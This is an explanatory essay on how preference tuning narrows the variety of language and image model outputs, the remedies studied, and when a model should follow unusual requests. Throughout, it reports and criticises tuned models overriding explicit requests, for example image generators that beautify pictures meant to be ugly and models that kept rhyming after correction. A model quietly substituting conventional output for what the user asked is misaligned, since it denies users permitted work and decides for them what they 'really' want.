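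With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per prompt, gacha decoding gave 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling on everyday open-ended requests. Diversity here means the effective number of different answers, counting only those that scored above 95% of the average quality from ordinary sampling. Gacha decoding needed about 55 answers to match the variety of 256 answers from plain lists. The saving in computation must be smaller than the saving in finished answers, because each gacha answer requires several rounds of listing and choosing.

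When the model rather than the software picked from the model's list, diversity on these requests fell by half, from 10.6 to 5.3. The model tended to choose options near the middle of the list. In verbalized sampling too, a user who asks the model to draw one of the five jokes may bring back some of the bias that the list was meant to avoid.

Gacha decoding also worked better with models that were better at following instructions. In the Qwen 3.5 family, ordinary sampling tended to become less varied on everyday requests as models improved, while Gacha decoding became more varied. Tuning can therefore narrow a model's default outputs while strengthening the instruction-following that a user needs to get more varied ones.

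### Why two studies seem to disagree

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through its training stages and concluded that the collapse of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (while the model is in use). Zhang and colleagues got a tuned model to show two thirds of its base model's diversity using only a prompt.

The two studies tested different interventions. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, but didn't ask for a list or a set of probabilities. Their result supports their view that training had built the narrowness into the weights, but it doesn't rule out that a different prompt could restore some variety. A model's weights determine its answers to every prompt, and a model that gives narrow answers when asked for one story may give more varied answers when asked for five.

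Prompting doesn't recover all of the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories in one conversation increased variety but left a clear gap between the tuned models and their base models. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a third of the base model's diversity is also still missing. Karouzos and colleagues are therefore right that some of the loss remains when the prompt changes, but their experiment doesn't show how much.

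### Choosing words from a base model and a tuned one

Raising the temperature is the oldest remedy, and Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why it works badly in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They tested 14 models and used a judge model to check which next tokens could lead to a sensible text. Many acceptable tokens were far down the models' rankings, mixed in with tokens that lead to nonsense. Raising the temperature therefore makes both more likely, and a cutoff that removes the nonsense also removes many good alternatives.

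The losses multiply over a long answer. If a strict cutoff excludes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, the model can produce only about 11% of the good texts (0.8¹⁰). Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens. Larger models ranked the tokens slightly better, but not enough to remove the problem.

A base model offers another source of alternatives. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Out of ten answers, the base model gave 8.13 different ones on average and the tuned model gave 2.58, but a reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.28 and the tuned model's at 7.62.

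BACo switches between a base model and a tuned model as it writes. In one version, the tuned model supplies function words such as "and" and "if". For other words, the program checks the probability of the base model's most likely next token. If that probability is below a set threshold, several continuations are plausible, so the base model supplies the token. Otherwise the tuned model does. When someone asks for a place to visit in the summer, the base model might supply the destination and the tuned model most of the sentence around it. Raising the threshold increases the share of tokens that come from the base model.

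The best version beat the strongest competing method by 21.3% on a combined score for diversity and quality, and human judgements supported the improvement. However, the user needs both models, so the method can't be used with most commercial chatbots.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines the two models differently, by putting some of the base model's layers back into the tuned one. The paper reports that this increased variety on open-ended questions while keeping most answers correct. With the same verbalized sampling prompt, the restored models were also more varied than the ordinary tuned ones in all three model families tested. Restoring the same number of layers at the very start or end of the network worked less well. The variety that tuning removes may therefore depend more on some layers than others. But restoring a layer undoes every stage of tuning at once, so the experiment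 can't show whether preference tuning was responsible for the lost variety.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Changing the training objective is a more direct test of preference tuning. In a method they call soft preference learning, Slocum and colleagues separate the two parts of the KL penalty. The part that rewards a wide spread of answers gets its own weight, α, and the part that holds the model to the reference keeps β. The model then maximises

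E[ r(x, y) ] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

where H(π), the entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its answers, and H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, grows when the reference model would rarely give them. If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. The best possible policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer a rhymed poem, the reference model writes both kinds equally often, and β is 0.1. Ordinary tuning makes 98% of poems rhyme. Doubling α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and setting α to 1 lowers it to 60%, the share of raters who prefer rhyme. A larger α also reduces imbalances that come from the reference model. If two answers have equal rewards but the reference model gives one 19 times as often, ordinary tuning keeps the ratio at 19 to 1, and doubling α reduces it to about 4.4 to 1.

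The new method works like temperature applied to whole answers, so it doesn't promote a nonsensical word merely because that word ranked second or third. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, one of its stories turned into fragments of code and foreign text. With α at twice β, the new method varied the names and relationships and wrote mostly coherent sentences, though one story introduced a character for no clear reason.

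The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the same preference data with soft preference learning and with DPO. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with raised temperature on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. On six of the nine, it beat every sampling method the team tried. Because the data and the starting model were the same, this is good evidence that the ordinary objective itself removes some variety. However, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how much variety earlier training had removed.

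Quality still fell at high settings. Plain DPO was best on easy and medium maths problems, where repeating the most reliable method makes sense. On the hardest problems in a set of school maths problems, where the model had up to 128 attempts, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10%. According to Slocum and colleagues' slides on the work, 30% to 40% of DPO's attempts were duplicates.

### Rewarding rare answers that are good

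Other methods change what the model learns to prefer. In diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer samples a pool of answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains the model to prefer the rarest answer above a quality threshold over the most common one below it. DARLING, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, multiplies an answer's quality score during reinforcement learning by a measure of how much it differs in meaning from the model's other answers. Either method does little to promote answers that are strange but useless. Wang and colleagues accept that such training increases diversity but warn that changing the model's distribution may weaken its safety and helpfulness.

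GX-Chen and colleagues instead calculate how much extra reward a rare answer needs. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks as an anchor one good answer that the reference model often gives. It then raises the reward of the other good answers until the best possible policy would give them all equally often. At β = 0.1, an answer with the same original reward as the anchor but a thousand times rarer gets an extra 0.69. If none of the answers is good, the rewards don't change and the model stays close to the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Changing the training target widened the results, which fits their explanation that the ordinary training target is already narrow.

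All three methods depend on a judgement of which answers are good. If the reward model scores every unrhymed poem below the threshold, MARA and DivPO do not make those poems more likely, however rare they are. They can spread a model's outputs across the answers that score above the threshold, but those answers may all be rhymed poems.

### Labelling the training text

Springer and colleagues address the loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning. During pretraining, they put a short label before each passage, describing details such as its topic, setting and characters. The model learns to write labels as varied as its training text, and then passages that fit them. The model also sees labels during fine-tuning, but this training adjusts only how it writes answers, not how it chooses labels. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a label, perhaps one that sets the story in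 Baghdad, and then writes the story.

For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Average accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was much smaller without the labels in pretraining, so a developer can't add the method to an existing base model and expect the full benefit. Another language model also has to label the training text. Nobody has shown that the result holds at the size of current commercial models.

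In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The experiment involved no preference tuning, so imitating a narrow set of examples is enough to narrow what a model writes. With labels, the topics of the models' stories depended much less on the examples.

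### More variety is not obedience

The experiments with these methods mostly used open-ended prompts and measured how much the answers differed. A model could do well on all of them and still ignore a specific request. For example, if someone asks for a story in which two neighbours never make peace, Gacha decoding could vary the setting and the cause of the quarrel, but the neighbours could still make peace in every story.

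Generating more answers can help if the model sometimes complies with the request. If a model returns the requested blurred photograph 35% of the time, five independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one. If it complies only 1% of the time, the chance is about 5%. Asking for improbable answers could backfire. When the prompt asks for a poem without rhyme, a model that follows the prompt well is unlikely to rhyme, so asking it for only unlikely answers might make it rhyme.

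A few of the tests come closer to unusual requests. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoid clichés, but they measured how much the answers varied, not whether each one avoided a cliché. Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instructions that a program can verify, but only to check for a severe loss of quality. Geng and colleagues checked whether varied pictures still matched their prompts, but the prompts were open-ended. Chen and colleagues came closest when they tested D²-Align on prompts that included dim scenes, though they didn't score each picture's tone against its own prompt.

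None of these remedies seems to have been tested on unusual requests paired with ordinary ones. This would take little new work, since a researcher could run the same pairs with and without the remedy and count how often the model substitutes something conventional. For verbalized sampling, the count should cover both the whole list and a single answer drawn from it at random. If a user asks for a story about an unresolved quarrel and the list has one such story and four reconciliations, a random draw still gives the wrong story four times out of five.

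## When a model should follow an unusual request

Counting overrides assumes that the model should have done what the user asked, which hardly anyone would defend for every request. Someone who asks for a 50-page summary of a two-page letter has probably made a typing error, and someone who asks for a forged medical certificate shouldn't get one. People disagree about how far a model should second-guess other unusual requests.

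### The case for doing as the user asks

Guo and colleagues found that some tuned image generators beautified pictures meant to be ugly. They argue that a generator is a tool, and that a tool extends its user's agency. They compare generators to Photoshop and say people choose AI because it offers similar control and takes less skill. On this view, popular taste is no more a reason to override an explicit request than it is to restrict what someone draws with a pencil.

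The comparison is weaker where the request leaves things open. Unlike a pencil, a generator given a ten-word prompt has to choose the angle, the background and many other details. Majority taste is a reasonable guide to those, and Guo and colleagues accept it as a default. But a user who writes "badly lit" has already chosen the lighting.

Their second argument is about power. Developers may steer a model away from some kinds of pictures to protect their reputation, avoid lawsuits or help their marketing. Guo and colleagues ask whether avoiding socially critical art protects the user or the company. They object that people can't resist a preference built into the model. An artist can argue with an editor or ignore a printed rule, but can't argue with a generator that makes every picture cheerful. The objection is overstated if the artist can switch to a model that follows the request, as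 Google's Nano Banana nearly always did in their tests. It would be a serious problem if every available model had the same default.

They also think overriding requests changes what people want. If a model presents a pretty picture as the correct response to a request for an ugly one, it implies that the user's taste is wrong, and users with minority tastes come under pressure to adopt the majority's. Their experiments tested only models, so they don't show whether this happens to people. The nearest evidence comes from studies of writing, in which Indian writers' texts moved towards American style when GPT-4o offered them suggestions. Evidence that such effects last after people stop using AI is still preliminary.

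Guo and colleagues use the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture to explain how a score could change people's aims. Value capture happens when people start basing their decisions on a simple, often numerical, stand-in for a rich and subtle value. Nguyen's examples include step counts, likes on social media and grade averages. A student who came to university out of curiosity might end up choosing easy courses to protect their average. People come to favour such measures because they are so clear. The danger is that people then pursue a different goal and defer to the judgement of whoever designed the measure.

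Guo and colleagues regard an aesthetic reward score as a classic case, because it reduces a value people have long disagreed about to one number. The idea fits developers well, since they report these scores, compete on them and train models to raise them, but it fits users less well. Someone who asks for a murky photograph never sees the score, so it can't replace their own standard the way a step count can. Seeing so many polished pictures might still shift their taste, but that would be a different process from the one Nguyen describes.

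### The case for conventional results

Most users want conventional results, which is a good reason to make them the default but a poor reason to ignore an explicit request, because people who make unusual requests are not typical users. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 picture requests come from people who want something ugly, and 400 of those requests use the word "ugly". Suppose also that 20 of the other 99,500 requests use the word, perhaps to complain about an earlier picture. Then 400 of the 420 requests containing "ugly", or 95%, come from people who want an ugly picture, even though 99.5% of all requests come from people who want an attractive one.

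A second argument is that odd wording is often a mistake, though how often depends heavily on the kind of oddity. Suppose 20,000 of every 100,000 requests for stories contain an accidental spelling mistake, and only 100 come from people who want a misspelled story. Even if all 100 also misspell something in their prompts, only about 0.5% of the prompts with spelling mistakes come from users who want them in the story. A model should ignore the mistakes in nearly all these prompts. But an explicit request for spelling mistakes is different, because people rarely ask for them by accident.

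Developers also have to answer for what their models produce. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A company may reasonably refuse to produce some legal content, but that doesn't justify secretly substituting something else. An open refusal protects the company at least as well and lets the user look elsewhere.

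Guo and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience to please the majority. They see no trade-off, which is probably right for a single clear request. This is less obvious for ambiguous requests, because a model that takes unusual wording literally more often will also act on more wording mistakes.

### Taste and pluralism

A separate question is whether a model should have conventional taste at all. According to Guo and colleagues, the philosopher Alice Helliwell argued in 2024 that we might not want AI to fully share human aesthetic values, and raised concerns about alignment's effect on creativity. Her argument would support a model that surprises people when they leave the choice open, as Wordcraft surprised Ken Liu. It doesn't settle what a model should do with a clear request. If someone asks for a plain, sentimental verse for a birthday card, a model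 with adventurous taste that writes something experimental has also ignored the request.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could serve people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in one response. A steerably pluralistic model adopts whichever perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

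Asked for metaphors for time, one kind of pluralistic model would offer a river, a thief and a weaver together. A steerable model would avoid rivers if told to, and a distributionally pluralistic model would say "river" about as often as people do. The two complaints about preference tuning are that it makes models repeat one answer far more often than people do, which is a lack of distributional pluralism, and that it makes them override requests, which is a lack of steerability.

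### What developers now say

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this as grasping what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word.

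Under the new Spec, a model shouldn't use that principle to justify giving someone a lovely picture when they asked for a badly lit one, even if it predicts they would be happier with it. The Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user think again, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a model could offer a well-lit version alongside the dark one, but not in place of it.

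The Spec also ranks its rules. According to Mowshowitz, the user can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, while a "guideline" is a weaker default that context alone can override. A clear request for ugliness should therefore override any default preference for beauty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. The new advice on using conversations and memories suggests that "people" means the individual user. Adapting to the public's preferences would restore majority taste. For some things, such as arguing for one side of a question, the Spec requires an explicit request, not the model's guess about what the user wants.

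OpenAI says its models follow instructions, even when some people would dislike the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". It argues that training models to obey only instructions it considers good for society would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same argument applies at least as well to taste, where a company has even less claim to know better than the user.

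Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In its own tests, based on an earlier version, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests cover every kind of behaviour, including tone and personality, so a model could score 87% and still handle unusual requests badly.

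Anthropic relies more on judgement. When it announced the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it wanted to explain its reasons to the models so that they could apply broad principles in new situations. It keeps fixed rules, called "hard constraints", for some especially high-stakes behaviour. It concedes that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but says they can work badly in unforeseen situations. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". Relying on judgement suits odd requests, because no list of rules could cover them all. But training may have given the model's judgement the same conventional leanings that users complain about.

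Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft places human control above completing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. This matters most for requests a model isn't allowed to fulfil, and it gives little help in deciding what "make it rough" means.

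### Four kinds of request

When a user asks for something like "a portrait of a fisherman" without saying whether the picture should be attractive, a popular style is a fair default because it doesn't override any preference the user has expressed. Whether the default should be the same every time is a separate question about output diversity.

A model should follow an explicit and harmless request, such as "a badly lit portrait of a fisherman, with the face half lost in shadow", whatever most people would prefer. The user is unlikely to have asked for this by mistake, because they described the same effect twice. The model can say that it thinks the picture would look better with more light, as long as it makes the dark one.

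The model should refuse an explicit and harmful request or offer a safer alternative, and should tell the user that it is doing so. Developers also have to distinguish harmful images from merely unpleasant ones, such as a weeping face. Guo and colleagues criticize earlier safety research for labelling pictures as "self-harm" or "violence" purely because they showed negative emotions. They are more sympathetic to a proposal to let service operators set different safety levels for different age groups, since a limit suitable for a school needn't apply to a professional illustrator.

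That leaves ambiguous requests, where the words could be deliberate or a mistake.

### A rule for ambiguous requests

Let p be the probability that the user meant the unusual wording. Suppose that overriding a meant request costs the user 5 units of time and annoyance, and that obeying a slip costs 2. The numbers are invented, but overriding could well be the worse mistake, because a user who made a slip can correct the prompt, while one whose clear prompt failed may not know what else to try. The expected cost of the conventional result is 5p and the expected cost of obeying is 2(1 − p). Obeying is better when

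2(1 − p) < 5p, or p > 2/7

The model should therefore follow the request once the chance that the user meant it exceeds about 29%, even if a slip is more likely. In general, if overriding a request the user meant does harm m and following a slip does harm s, the threshold is s/(s + m).

The two sides disagree partly about how much weight each error deserves. Someone who worries mainly about embarrassing mistakes might swap the two weights, which raises the threshold to 5/7, or 71%. Guo and colleagues would presumably add the harm of teaching users to want the default. If that doubles the weight of an override to 10, the threshold falls to 2/12, or 17%. This harm builds up over many requests, so a rater comparing two outputs for one prompt would probably miss it.

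The model can also ask the user what they meant. If a question adds a loss of 0.5 and always settles the matter, asking beats both guesses when 0.5 is less than both 5p and 2(1 − p), which holds when p is between 10% and 75%. If the loss is 1, asking is better only when p is between 20% and 50%. If the loss is more than 10/7, or about 1.43, the model should always guess, because the better guess never has a higher expected loss than that. It reaches 10/7 when p is 2/7, where the two guesses have the same expected loss.

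A fourth option is to obey and add a short note, such as "I kept the spelling mistakes; tell me if you want them corrected." Suppose reading the note adds a loss of 0.2 but reduces the loss for obeying a slip from 2 to 0.5, because the user notices the misunderstanding at once. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.5(1 − p).

| Chance the user meant it | Conventional result | Obey | Ask first | Obey with a note | Cheapest |
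|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Conventional result |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Ask first |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Obey with a note |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Obey with a note |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Obey |

With these values, adding a note replaces most of the questions, and asking first is best only when p is between 10% and 40%. Mowshowitz's summary of the new Model Spec similarly recommends that when a request is ambiguous, the model cover all the possibilities where it can and ask for clarification as needed.

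The harm from a wrong guess depends on the task. A chatbot can write another short poem in seconds, so a wrong guess does little harm. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of a model that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. A slip or misreading there could cause far more trouble than asking a question first.

Estimating p is the harder problem. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), Gwern argues for models that learn to imitate one user's values, to amplify that person rather than replace them. Such a model might know that a particular photographer often wants blur. But a user's history can also mislead. After 200 requests for polished pictures, a request for a rough one looks like a slip, although the user may simply want a change. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the Spec advises models to use context without letting it override the details of a request.

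The user's next message is often better evidence of what they want than their history. A reply like "no, I really do want it badly lit" raises p to nearly 1, so a second override is much harder to excuse than the first. The early GPT models that kept rhyming after researchers pointed out the problem failed in this easier case.

### Three requests

Suppose a user asks for "an ugly portrait of a man in a green coat". On the invented figures above, 95% of people who use the word "ugly" mean it, so the model should obey. It is still unclear whether the man or the painting should be ugly, but a flattering portrait is wrong either way. The model could choose one and let the user correct it, or make one of each. The answer changes if the user names a classmate and says the picture is for the school group chat. That request is explicit and harmful, so the rule for ambiguous requests no longer applies.

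A story with deliberate spelling errors is also easy if the user says so, for example by asking for a diary by a seven-year-old who can't spell. The errors are almost certainly intended, and correcting them would ruin the diary. The decision is harder when a user pastes in a page of their own fiction, full of mistakes, and asks the model to continue in the same style. They may want the mistakes as part of the narrator's voice, or they may not have noticed them. If p is 30%, obeying has an expected loss of 1.4 and correcting the spelling has one of 1.5. Asking reduces the loss to 0.5 and obeying with a note reduces it to 0.55, so both are far better than either silent guess.

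Suppose someone asks for a summary of the first Moon landing that gives the year as 1968. The landing was in 1969, so the user may have misremembered, or may be writing alternative history. Following a mistaken request does more harm here than with a portrait, because the user may pass the summary on to people who will believe it. If that raises the loss from 2 to 10, the threshold for obeying becomes 10/15, or 67%. If p, the probability that the user meant 1968, is 30%, the expected loss is 7 for obeying, 1.5 for silently correcting the date, and 0.5 for asking. The model should ask, or give the right date and say that it has changed it.

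More context from the user would change this answer too. If the summary is for a quiz in which pupils have to find the mistake, the user clearly wants the false date, and including it deceives no one because the pupils know to look for an error. If the user has pasted in an article that gives the year as 1968 and wants it summarized, a faithful summary keeps the error, preferably with a note. If the user wants the false date to pass off a forged document as genuine, the model should refuse, even when there is no doubt that the user meant it.
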